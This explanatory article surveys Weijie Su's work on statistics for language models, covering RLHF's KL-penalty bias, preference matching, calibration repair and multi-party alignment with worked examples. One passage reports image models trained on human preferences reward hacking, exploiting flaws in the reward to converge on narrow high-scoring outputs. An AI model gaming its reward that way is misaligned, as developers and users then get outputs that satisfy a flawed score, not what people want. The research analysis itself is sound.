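# Weijie Su on the statistical foundations of RLHF, preference collapse and watermarking

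## Who Weijie Su is and why he thinks language models need statistics

Weijie Su is a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, on leave since 2026 to work at OpenAI. His recent research concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge collections of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). To write an answer, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. Su thinks statistics is naturally suited to studying a system that learns from data and produces random output. He and his coauthors have worked mainly on aligning models with people who disagree about what a good answer is, and on detecting text that carries a watermark, a statistical signal hidden in the model's random choices.

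Su entered Peking University's School of Mathematical Sciences in 2007 and received a PhD in statistics from Stanford in 2016 under Emmanuel Candès, a leading figure in high-dimensional statistics. He then made his academic career at Wharton, which promoted him to full professor in 2026. In February of that year the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS) chose him for its Presidents' Award, given annually to a statistician aged 40 or under. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics published a citation that lists his work on generative AI ahead of his work on privacy, peer review, optimisation and deep learning theory. Su announced on 30 May that he was joining OpenAI. He collected the prize in Boston on 5 August. Yap (2026), in *PKU Alumnus Su Weijie Wins Statistics' Top Honor, the COPSS Presidents' Award*, describes the move to OpenAI as academic leave, so he keeps his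 chair. A Chinese news report from the same week, Ifeng's *苏炜杰获“统计学界的诺贝尔奖”* (2026), lists him as a professor of statistics, mathematics and computer science at Penn and co-director of its machine learning research centre.

He explained the move in *独家专访｜苏炜杰加入OpenAI* (2026), an interview with the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had followed Su's work on optimisation for years, approached him on a video call in December 2025. Su said that his group at Penn had ideas for AI algorithms but lacked the computing power to test them at scale, and that questions he had long cared about now come up in earnest at the frontier laboratories. He would not say what he works on at OpenAI, but Leiphone describes it as related to model training.

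### The case for statistical foundations

Su (2025) made his general case to fellow statisticians in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, written in May 2025 and revised in January 2026. He uses "statistics" to mean methods that estimate quantities a person can interpret and attach a measure of uncertainty to the estimate. In the broader sense of anything that learns patterns from data, which includes neural networks, the answer to the title's question is trivially yes. Language models are designed purely for prediction, so it is not obvious that their builders have any use for statistics in Su's narrower sense.

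One reason language models might need statistics is that they depend so much on data. Earlier prediction methods relied on people to pick out the features that mattered. A language model takes in prose, code and numbers and converts all of it into long lists of numbers, and most of its abilities come from the contents of its training set. Su notes that developers often publish a model's weights but almost never the composition of its training data, which he takes as a sign of how much the data matters. Working out which mixture of web pages, books and code produces which abilities is much like the problems statisticians solve with regression.

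The other reason is that language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. A doctor who relies on a model's answer needs to know how much the answers vary and whether the model's expressed confidence matches its accuracy. Randomness is also useful, because without it there would be no room to hide a watermark in the choice of tokens.

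Su also argues that for many problems statistics is the most practical approach, and perhaps the only one. This stronger claim relies on his view that language models are black boxes and will stay so. Physicists can often deduce how a system behaves from known laws and use data to check the deduction. Neuroscientists mostly cannot, so they rely on statistical inference. Su thinks studying language models is more like neuroscience, for two reasons. First, the models have billions to nearly trillions of parameters, and both theory and experience suggest that good performance requires this size. Second, there is no single correct design. The Transformer is the dominant architecture, but others also work well, and developers can train it successfully with various algorithms. Su thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will derive the behaviour of such systems from neat closed-form laws.

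The weaker part of this argument is the inference that models are opaque because many designs work. Engineers can build a bridge in several ways and still understand each one. The variety does count against a single theory that covers every model, and Su doesn't expect one. He predicts a "mosaic" of methods, each built for a particular problem. Some already exist. Conformal prediction, for instance, uses a model's output to produce a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing a right one, however the model works inside. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, can account for the difficulty of questions in AI benchmarks. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must state falsehoods at some minimum rate, though Su considers their model of facts highly stylised. Much of this research needs only paid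 access to an existing model, which a university department can afford.

Su ends by warning his fellow statisticians against waiting, as they like to do, until the field settles and its problems become well defined. He says computer scientists, many of whom now have solid statistical training, will not wait. With so much engineering and business at stake, early methods may stay in use even if better ones come later.

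Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, recommended Su's argument as a fair summary of what a growing number of researchers think. In the comments, a co-author of the textbook *Regression and Other Stories*, apparently the statistician Andrew Gelman, objected to the title of Su's paper. Language models already exist and serve many functions, the commenter wrote, so they do not strictly need new statistical ideas but would "benefit" from them, which is the word Su himself uses in his abstract. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because Su's examples show methods that improve a model or make it easier to trust, and none shows development stalling for lack of statisticians. Another commenter doubted that statistics would even benefit the evaluation of models, one of Su's favourite areas, arguing that error bars on a benchmark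 score capture sampling error while most of the real uncertainty comes from the mismatch between the benchmark and the user's own task. That is a fair complaint against a narrow kind of statistics, and Su partly shares the concern. He compares tuning models to benchmarks with p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until a result looks significant.

### Whether interpretability will open the box

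Su's case for statistics assumes that language models are black boxes, and he doubts that mechanistic interpretability will fully change that. This field tries to reverse-engineer a neural network by identifying the internal computations that produce its output. Su concedes that full success would perhaps remove the need for statistical approaches to the problems he lists. But he writes that interpretability studies take a great deal of computation and often explain local pieces of a model without making the whole predictable. Developers also keep changing architectures, scale and training recipes to improve performance, often to suit the hardware, so theorists are still explaining one generation of models when the next arrives. Su calls this the hypothesis of perpetual black-box state-of-the-art models and traces the lag back to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the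 deep learning boom.

Su's hypothesis compares the speed of developing models with the speed of explaining them. He supports it with the general record since 2012 but doesn't measure the gap. People did most of the explaining in that period by hand, so explanation might accelerate along with development if AI systems came to do much of the interpretability work. The hypothesis also concerns only the newest models, and a hospital that has used the same model for two years might care more about a full account of that model.

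The two approaches are also compatible. Interpretability researchers use statistics when they record a network's internal activity, fit simpler models to it and test whether a supposed feature predicts behaviour. Su's description of how to study a black box includes "intermediate measurements" and hidden factors alongside inputs and outputs. His case is therefore strongest against the hope of a complete first-principles theory, and much weaker against interpretability as people practise it.

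Some of the opacity has a simpler cause, which is company secrecy. Hullman remarks that several of Su's problems arise because the models are proprietary. For example, outsiders struggle to link training data to abilities when companies keep the data secret, and one of the open problems Su lists is how to stop competitors from training small models on a large model's output. If companies disclosed more, some of the opacity would clear up without any new science.

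### What the laboratories use

The evidence that AI laboratories use statistical methods is good, but there is much less evidence that they get those methods from statisticians. Su's most concrete example is speculative sampling, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built into its V3 model. A small, fast model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write each one. Let $P$ be the large model's distribution for the next token and $Q$ the small model's. The procedure keeps a drafted token $x$ with probability $\min\{1, P(x)/Q(x)\}$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from the positive part of $P - Q$, rescaled to sum to one.

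Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the large model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The small model drafts the first token too often, so the procedure keeps it only three times in four, which leaves it with a probability of 0.6. The procedure always keeps the second token, which contributes 0.2. It rejects the remaining 20 percent of drafts and replaces each with the second token, which raises that token's probability to 0.4. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, and the system has accepted 80 percent of the small model's drafts. This is rejection sampling, a much older statistical technique.

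Scaling laws are another case. These empirical formulas describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly towards a floor as the number of parameters and the amount of training text grow. Developers use them to decide how large a model to train before they pay for it. Alignment is a third case, since the usual way to learn from human judgements is based on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

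However, researchers at Google and DeepMind introduced speculative sampling for language models, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did the best-known work on scaling laws. These examples support Su's belief that statistical thinking is useful, and also his fear that people outside the field will do it. They lend little support to the idea that laboratories depend on his discipline. In the position paper, Su names no company that has adopted an alignment or watermarking method from his group. His recruitment by OpenAI shows that one laboratory values statistical skills, but not which methods it uses.

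### Alignment tax, synthetic data and the middle scale

In the Leiphone interview, Su applied the same outlook to problems that developers complain about, such as the alignment tax, which is the loss of ability that can follow when developers train a model to behave as people wish. He accepted that there is a trade-off, since a model cannot be best on every measure at once, but thought that developers can reduce it and that the loss shrinks as models become more capable. He gave no figures to support this judgement.

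He was firmer about synthetic data, text that AI systems write and developers then use for training. Researchers have warned of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety and drift away from real data. Su considers this almost inevitable when developers repeatedly feed raw output back in, because the model becomes a closed system, cut off from the world. He loosely compared the process to the growth of entropy. If people or an environment help select and correct the synthetic text, the system is open and need not degrade. In his view, whether new information enters the loop matters more than whether a machine wrote the text.

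When asked whether scaling laws are reaching a limit, Su said the question has no complete answer because data is not one well-defined variable. Two datasets of equal size can differ in how much information they contain or how well they cover rare cases, and a scaling law that holds on one may fail on the other.

Su compared a large model to a big physical system and said that theory tends to guide practice at the two ends of the scale. At the small end, it can help with the design of training algorithms such as Muon, a recent optimiser; at the large end, there are scaling laws. The hard part is in between, where data, model, tasks and human feedback interact, much as physics has been more successful with particles and the cosmos than with living things. By this account, alignment from human feedback falls in the middle region, where mathematics has had the least success in guiding practice.

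The remark also helps reconcile two of his views that seem to conflict. The position paper calls a grand unifying foundation unlikely, yet Yap reports that Su hopes to help build a mathematical theory of AI at OpenAI. In the abstract of his talk *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Deep Learning*, Su contrasts today's largely empirical progress with relativity and quantum mechanics, which developed alongside rigorous mathematics. The two positions are compatible if he expects real theory at the extremes and a patchwork in the middle, though he has not put it that way.

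Su appears to have published no view on catastrophic risk from AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The position paper treats trustworthiness as a matter of preferences, privacy, fairness and reliability, and the Leiphone interview does not discuss catastrophic risk. In *甲小姐对话苏炜杰* (2026), a podcast interview with the Chinese technology outlet Jiazi Guangnian, the hosts list AI safety among the problems a mathematical theory might help solve. Su compares 2026 in the interview to a second Copernican moment, in which people discover they are not the only intelligent beings, but the comparison is about humanity's place and implies no estimate of danger.

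### Other work

In his other research, Su also looks for simple quantities that summarise complicated systems. With Jinshuo Dong and Aaron Roth, he developed Gaussian differential privacy, which measures how well a person's data is protected by how hard it is to tell whether their record is in the dataset. This must be at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a bell curve with variance 1 is centred at 0 or at some small number μ. Zhiqi Bu, Dong, Qi Long and Su then used this definition to get a tighter estimate of the privacy lost when developers train neural networks with added noise.

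Cong Fang, Hangfeng He, Long and Su proposed the layer-peeled model, a simplified model of a deep classifier that treats its last-layer features as free variables to optimise. They used it to predict minority collapse, in which a network cannot tell some classes apart because they are too rare in the training data. Hangfeng He and Su also reported two empirical laws. The law of data separation is that each layer of a trained classifier improves the separation between classes by roughly the same factor. The law of next-token prediction is that each layer of a language model contributes about equally to the accuracy of the prediction.

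Su and coauthors including Jiachen Wang and Boaz Barak suggested addressing the dispute over copyrighted training data by paying copyright owners according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each owner's share reflects how much their data adds, on average, to every possible combination of the other owners' data.

The Isotonic Mechanism adjusts peer review scores at AI conferences. Authors with several submissions rank them by quality, and the organisers replace the reviewers' scores with the closest scores consistent with the ranking. If an author ranks paper A above paper B but the reviewers gave A a 6 and B a 7, both end up with 6.5. The International Conference on Machine Learning adopted the mechanism in 2026. In a follow-up, Su, Bingxin Zhao and colleagues found that authors' rankings predict the later impact of papers better than peer review does (Bouloutian, 2026, *Why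 Authors Are Better at Predicting Impact Than Peer Review*).

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Su's work on alignment begins with a criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant. The method starts from a reference model, which already writes fluent text and has usually had some training on example answers. For a prompt $x$, the reference model gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Such a probability distribution over responses is called a policy. RLHF replaces the reference policy with a new one, $\pi$, in three steps.

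Developers begin by collecting many thousands of comparisons. For each one, they sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better.

Next they fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. People supply choices and not scores, so the developers need an assumption that links the two, and they take it from Bradley and Terry:

$$\mathbb{P}(y \text{ is preferred to } y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}$$

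The odds of preferring $y$ equal the exponential of the difference in reward. If 75 of 100 people prefer response A to response B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the reward of A exceeds that of B by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Only the difference matters, since adding the same constant to both scores leaves the formula unchanged. The developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it until the choices people made are as probable as possible.

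The Bradley–Terry model is a strong assumption. It gives each response a single score, so if people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Real preferences need not follow this rule, and majority preferences can even form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The scores also pool everyone's preferences, so a gap of 1.10 between the scores of A and B may mean that each person picks A three times in four, or that three quarters of people always pick A and one quarter always pick B.

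Finally the developers train the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

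$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Developers include it because the reward model is only an estimate, reliable mainly for text similar to what people compared. Without the penalty, the policy would soon learn to produce odd responses that the reward model overrates.

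The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reference model produces A and B equally often, that A has a reward of 1.10 and B a reward of 0, and that training moves the policy to 90 percent A. The average reward rises by 0.44, from 0.55 to 0.99, and the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.37. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.74, which is more than the gain in reward. With β at 1, the net gain is 0.07, and with β at 0.1 it is 0.40, so training will move the policy well past 90 percent A. One person in four preferred B, but nothing in the objective requires the policy to keep producing B for them. In the extreme case, which Su and his coauthors call preference collapse, the policy almost never produces B.

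## How RLHF distorts preferences and how preference matching corrects it

Standard RLHF can misrepresent what people prefer even when its reward model captures their preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and five colleagues, including Su, made this argument in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). Other researchers had mostly blamed lopsided models on overfitted reward models or on squeezing many people's tastes into one score. Xiao and colleagues found a separate bias in the KL penalty, which passes on the reference model's leanings. Jiancong Xiao led the work as a postdoctoral researcher under Su and Qi Long. According to a University of Pennsylvania notice, the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* has since published it in a special issue on AI.

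The exact proportions matter when someone uses a model to find out what people want. In the paper's example, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. Its choice should depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

### A bias that survives a perfect reward model

The objective of standard RLHF has an exact solution, which researchers knew before this paper. If the model can represent any distribution and training finds the best one, the result is

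$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the denominators cancel and leave the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

When β is 1, the last factor equals the odds that people prefer A to B under the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF therefore multiplies the human odds by the reference model's odds, and it reproduces the human preference only if the reference model assigns A and B equal probability.

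Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B, so the human odds are 7 to 3. If the reference model produces A and B in the ratio 90 to 10, the trained policy has odds of 21 to 1 and produces A about 95 percent of the time. If the reference ratio is 10 to 90, the odds become 7 to 27 and the policy produces A about 21 percent of the time. The policy then favours B even though most people prefer A, the reward model is exactly right and the training worked as intended.

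RLHF raises the human odds to the power 1/β, so a small β causes a different distortion. With a reference model that favours neither response, a 70/30 preference stays 70/30 at β = 1, but becomes about 84/16 at β = 0.5 and 99.98/0.02 at β = 0.1. This sharpening always favours the majority, whereas the reference model can favour either response. With the 10/90 reference, the two effects would cancel at a β of about 0.28. That value depends on both the human and reference odds, so no single β is right for every prompt.

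Stopping the training early doesn't solve the problem either, because a policy moving from a 10/90 reference to a 21/79 target need not pass through 70/30. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't help, since the reference model's odds stay in the formula.

A response's probability falls to exactly zero only if the reference model already gives it zero or there is no penalty. Without a penalty, even a 51/49 preference makes the policy always choose the favourite. But a probability can come close to zero in other cases too. With the same 70/30 preference, a 99/1 reference gives A 99.6 percent, and a 1/99 reference gives A 2.3 percent. The reference model can therefore nearly eliminate the majority's choice as well as the minority's.

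The KL penalty in RLHF makes collapse onto a narrow set of answers less likely than it would be with no penalty. Teachers often present it as a protection for diversity, as do 2026 lecture slides from IRDTA, which runs deep learning courses. Xiao and colleagues object that the penalty protects the diversity of the reference model's answers, which may differ from the diversity of people's preferences.

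### Deriving the correction

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make the human proportions the optimum. They replaced the KL term with an unknown function $R$ of a response's probability. For one prompt with $k$ possible responses, the task is to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i \big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i = 1$$

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ must vanish at the optimum:

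$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \lambda = 0$$

The policy they want is $\pi_i = e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two responses to many. They call a policy with this property preference matching. Taking logarithms gives $r_i = \ln \pi_i + c$, where $c$ is the same for every response. Substituting this for $r_i$ leaves an equation in $R$ alone:

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\ln \pi + \text{constant}$$

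The penalty has to work whatever the human proportions turn out to be, so the equation must hold for every value of π. Differentiating it gives

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R$. Integrating $-1/\pi$ twice and dividing by π produces the solution:

$$R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants don't change which policy is optimal. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's total, and so does the last term, which averages to $k C_2$ over the responses. The remaining term, $-\ln \pi$, averages to the Shannon entropy of the policy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Preference matching therefore maximises the average reward plus the entropy.

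The 70/30 example confirms this. Let B have a reward of 0 and A a reward of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. A policy that always gives A has no entropy and scores 0.85. A 90/10 policy scores 1.09 and a 50/50 policy 1.12. The 70/30 policy has the highest possible score, 1.20.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older technique, uses the same objective with an adjustable weight on the entropy. A weight of τ makes the policy proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, so only τ = 1 matches preferences. Engineers normally tune the weight to improve performance, but the Bradley–Terry model sets it to 1 because each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds that a response is preferred by $e$. Standard RLHF reduces to the new objective when β is 1 and the reference model gives every possible response the same probability.

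The May 2024 version of the paper extends the result to preference models that replace the exponential with another increasing function. Its proof treats the normalising sum as a constant added to every reward, which is valid only for exponentials, so the proof does not establish the extension. This does not affect the result for the Bradley–Terry model.

### Why the plain method fails on text

Plain preference matching broke down on real text when Xiao and colleagues tried it on OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step. It was about 7 with standard RLHF and about 2,344 with preference matching. The gap was much smaller on the larger Llama-2-7B, with 5.48 for standard RLHF and 7.15 for preference matching, but one of the sample texts from preference matching repeats the word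 "thank" to the end.

The likely cause is the number of possible responses. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. The entropy term rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. For one sensible answer to be as probable as all the nonsense together, its reward would have to be about 108 higher, while a 3 to 1 preference corresponds to a gap of only 1.1. Reward models aren't trained to make such distinctions. In standard RLHF, the reference model, which is the source of the bias, also keeps the output readable by giving nonsense almost no probability.

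The remedy is a conditional version that uses the reference model only to decide what counts as natural text. The entropy term applies if the reference model gives a response a probability of at least a threshold α. Below the threshold, the objective keeps the ordinary KL term with a weight of 1. Xiao and colleagues proved that the optimal policy then matches preferences among the responses above the threshold, but they concede that this definition of natural text is somewhat arbitrary.

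### The experiments

The 2024 experiments used OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, both small by current standards. The data came from a public collection of human comparisons between assistant responses, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. The team used a fifth of the data for fine-tuning on example answers, two fifths for training the reward model and two fifths for reinforcement learning.

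To measure success, they generated two responses to each test prompt. Their score was the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the preference implied by the reward model, averaged over all prompts. Zero would mean a perfect match. The table shows the settings behind the paper's headline improvements of 29 and 41 percent.

| Model | Method | Divergence | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
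|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Conditional matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard RLHF | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Conditional matching, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |

The conditional method had the lower divergence in all 18 combinations of model, α and β, by between 7 and 41 percent, but the match remained poor. A policy would have a divergence of 1.57 if it always chose a response that the reward model gave only a 21 percent chance of being preferred. The divergence would be about 0.69 if it always chose the same one of two responses that the reward model rated equal.

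One side effect was that responses roughly doubled in length, probably because a response's entropy adds up over its tokens, so a longer text receives a larger bonus. Another was that entropy, by the paper's measure, fell even though the method was designed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses to which the reference model already assigns high probability.

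Thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 make sense only for single tokens, but the theorem concerns whole responses. At most two responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.5, and a 100-token text normally has a probability close to zero. If the code worked token by token, the theorem's guarantee doesn't directly cover what the team ran.

Another difficulty is that, in the experiments, the policy had to match the learned reward divided by β. Xiao and colleagues defend this by saying that reward models tend to overfit, so a rescaled reward may be closer to the truth. But at β = 0.1, which gave the best OPT result, a 70/30 preference in the original reward model becomes a target of 99.98/0.02. A policy that hits this target has collapsed, unless the original reward badly understates how strong people's preferences are.

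### Wordings, opinions and right answers

The theory deals with the probability of a particular string of words, but the worry about minorities concerns opinions, which can each be worded in many ways. Suppose that people prefer coffee to tea by 70 to 30, and that the model can recommend coffee in nine equally good wordings and tea in only one. Preference matching gives each coffee wording 7/3 of the probability of the tea wording, so coffee gets about 95 percent of the total. A policy that matches preferences perfectly can therefore produce the same distortion that the 90/10 reference model caused earlier.

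The evidence for collapse in real models has a similar weakness. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They acknowledge that response length may explain this. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length. If each token has a probability of about one fifth, ten extra tokens make a response roughly ten million times less likely. The reference model will then seem to overwhelmingly prefer one answer to another that expresses the same view. To show that RLHF suppresses opinions, researchers would have to group responses by meaning and compare the groups with what people think.

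Matching is also the wrong goal for many questions. If 30 percent of labellers prefer a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, the model should not give that answer 30 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues say they require matching only where there is no single correct answer, but their objective does not distinguish those prompts from prompts that have one.

Even on matters of taste, the case for matching depends on how the model is used. If users are split 70/30 between two answers, each wants the one they prefer, and the model cannot tell users apart, matching satisfies 58 percent of them on average, while always giving the majority's answer satisfies 70 percent. Matching makes more sense when the model has to represent a population, as in the restaurant example, or when the same person asks for many suggestions.

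In 2025, Gölz and colleagues showed that when users differ, RLHF can fall exponentially far short of the best achievable average benefit to users. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 analysis, also traces the problem to the reference policy, which differs from the distribution of the responses people compared. It concludes that the shortfall is not inherent in the algorithm, and its title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". However, a policy can achieve a high average benefit and still fail to reproduce the proportions of users who hold each opinion.

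### The objective in 2026

Researchers still teach the KL-penalised objective as the core of RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial, both present it as the standard form. Both also cover direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, so its ideal target contains the same reference-model factor. Xiao and colleagues (2024) left a preference-matching version of DPO to future work.

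The objective covers a smaller part of post-training than it once did. Liu and colleagues also include feedback from AI systems and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Preference matching has little relevance to tasks with verifiable rewards, since they have right answers. The criticism applies best to the part of training that shapes tone, advice and opinion. The survey and the tutorial are teaching texts, though, so they are weak evidence of what the frontier laboratories run.

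In a newer paper, *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues report that image models trained on human preferences often converge on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, such as overexposed pictures or pictures in a single style. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward. Their finding supports the general worry about lost diversity, but it isn't evidence for the KL penalty mechanism, which operates even when the reward has no flaws.

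### Overconfidence after alignment

Su and his colleagues later used preference collapse to explain why aligned models are overconfident. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Language models are usually well calibrated after pretraining but lose this calibration during alignment, as OpenAI noticed with GPT-4. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that alignment teaches a model to put more weight on the preferred response in each pair than the share of people who prefer it justifies. This tendency then carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

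This account is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. Testing it directly would require aligning one model with standard RLHF and another with preference matching, then comparing their calibration. The study compares only ways to repair models after ordinary alignment, because users often have access only to the finished model.

The repair is further training on questions with known answers. The team took four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, one aligned by RLHF and three by DPO, and trained each on 3,000 questions from general-knowledge, medical and science tests. The basic version trains only on the answer letter. On 2,000 held-out questions, the models' average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.22–20.10 percent to 2.39–6.51 percent, and accuracy rose slightly on all four. GPT-4 judged the repaired models' answers better than the original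 models' in 46 to 62 percent of comparisons.

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's probabilities by one factor and leaves its choice of answer unchanged. It reduced the gap to between 5.98 and 11.26 percent, so the new method did better on every model. But that measure covers only the model's top answer. On a second measure, which covers the probabilities of all four options, temperature scaling did better on every model for the same held-out questions. On a separate science test, each method did better on two of the four models by the first measure.

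A second version of the repair also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The procedure sorts questions into bins by the model's current confidence and uses the accuracy in each bin as the target for that confidence. On the Llama model, accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 62 to 83 percent, but the calibration gap was 9 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the basic version. Both versions scored about 80 percent on the separate science test, so the extra accuracy did not transfer.

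Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with an accuracy threshold. Below it, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and above it some miscalibration is unavoidable. They do not know how to calculate the threshold for a given architecture. They tested only multiple-choice questions and leave free-form answers to later work.

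## Aligning a model when people disagree

Preference matching assumes that developers have merged everyone's judgements into one reward model. When labellers disagree, developers can instead learn a separate reward model for each group, or train directly on the pairwise preferences without a reward model. Su and his coauthors have studied both options.

### A reward model for each group

Zhong, Gao and colleagues, including Su, treat the labellers as several "parties" in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), first circulated as *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*. Each party is a person or a group with stable preferences. The method learns a reward model for each party, then picks a single policy for everyone by maximising a welfare function, which combines the parties' average rewards into one number.

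Utilitarian welfare is the mean of the parties' rewards. Nash welfare is their geometric mean, which drops sharply when any party gets very little. Egalitarian welfare is the reward of the worst-off party. The 2024 version used leximin, a refinement that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off party. With two parties and three possible policies, each function can favour a different policy:

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
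|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | **5** | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | **4.24** | 3 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The Nash result depends on where the reward scale starts. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant to make every value positive, and acknowledge that the constant can change which policy is best. If we add 10 to each party's reward in the table, the product of the two rewards becomes 209 for P and 208 for Q, so P now has the higher Nash welfare.

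To see why separate models help, suppose half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data every pair splits 50/50, so a single reward model scores all three responses equally. With separate models, maximizing either Nash or egalitarian welfare selects B, which is worth ½ to everyone. Utilitarian welfare is the same for all three, since each response averages ½. The choice of B depends on the paper's restriction to policies that always give the same response to a prompt, because a coin toss between A and C would also give each half of the population ½ on average.

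Separate models need more data. Zhong and colleagues describe each response by $d$ numerical features and assume that all parties' rewards depend on the same $r$ combinations of them, though each party weights the combinations differently. With $M$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each, the squared error in a party's estimated reward is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)$$

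where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The corresponding bound for one party learning alone is about $d/n$. With 1,000 features, 3 shared combinations and 100 parties, and leaving out constants and logarithms, each party needs data in proportion to 99 instead of 1,000. All the parties together still need 9,900, about ten times as much as a single reward model. To guard against errors in the estimates, the method chooses the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards that still fit the data.

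The guarantees assume that developers know which party made each comparison and that parties answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who showed that parties can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under such rules. Someone must also decide who counts as a party and how much weight each gets.

### When no reward model fits

Suppose three voters rank three responses. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter is consistent, but the group's preferences form a Condorcet cycle. No reward model can match these majorities, because that would require $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would give all three responses the same score.

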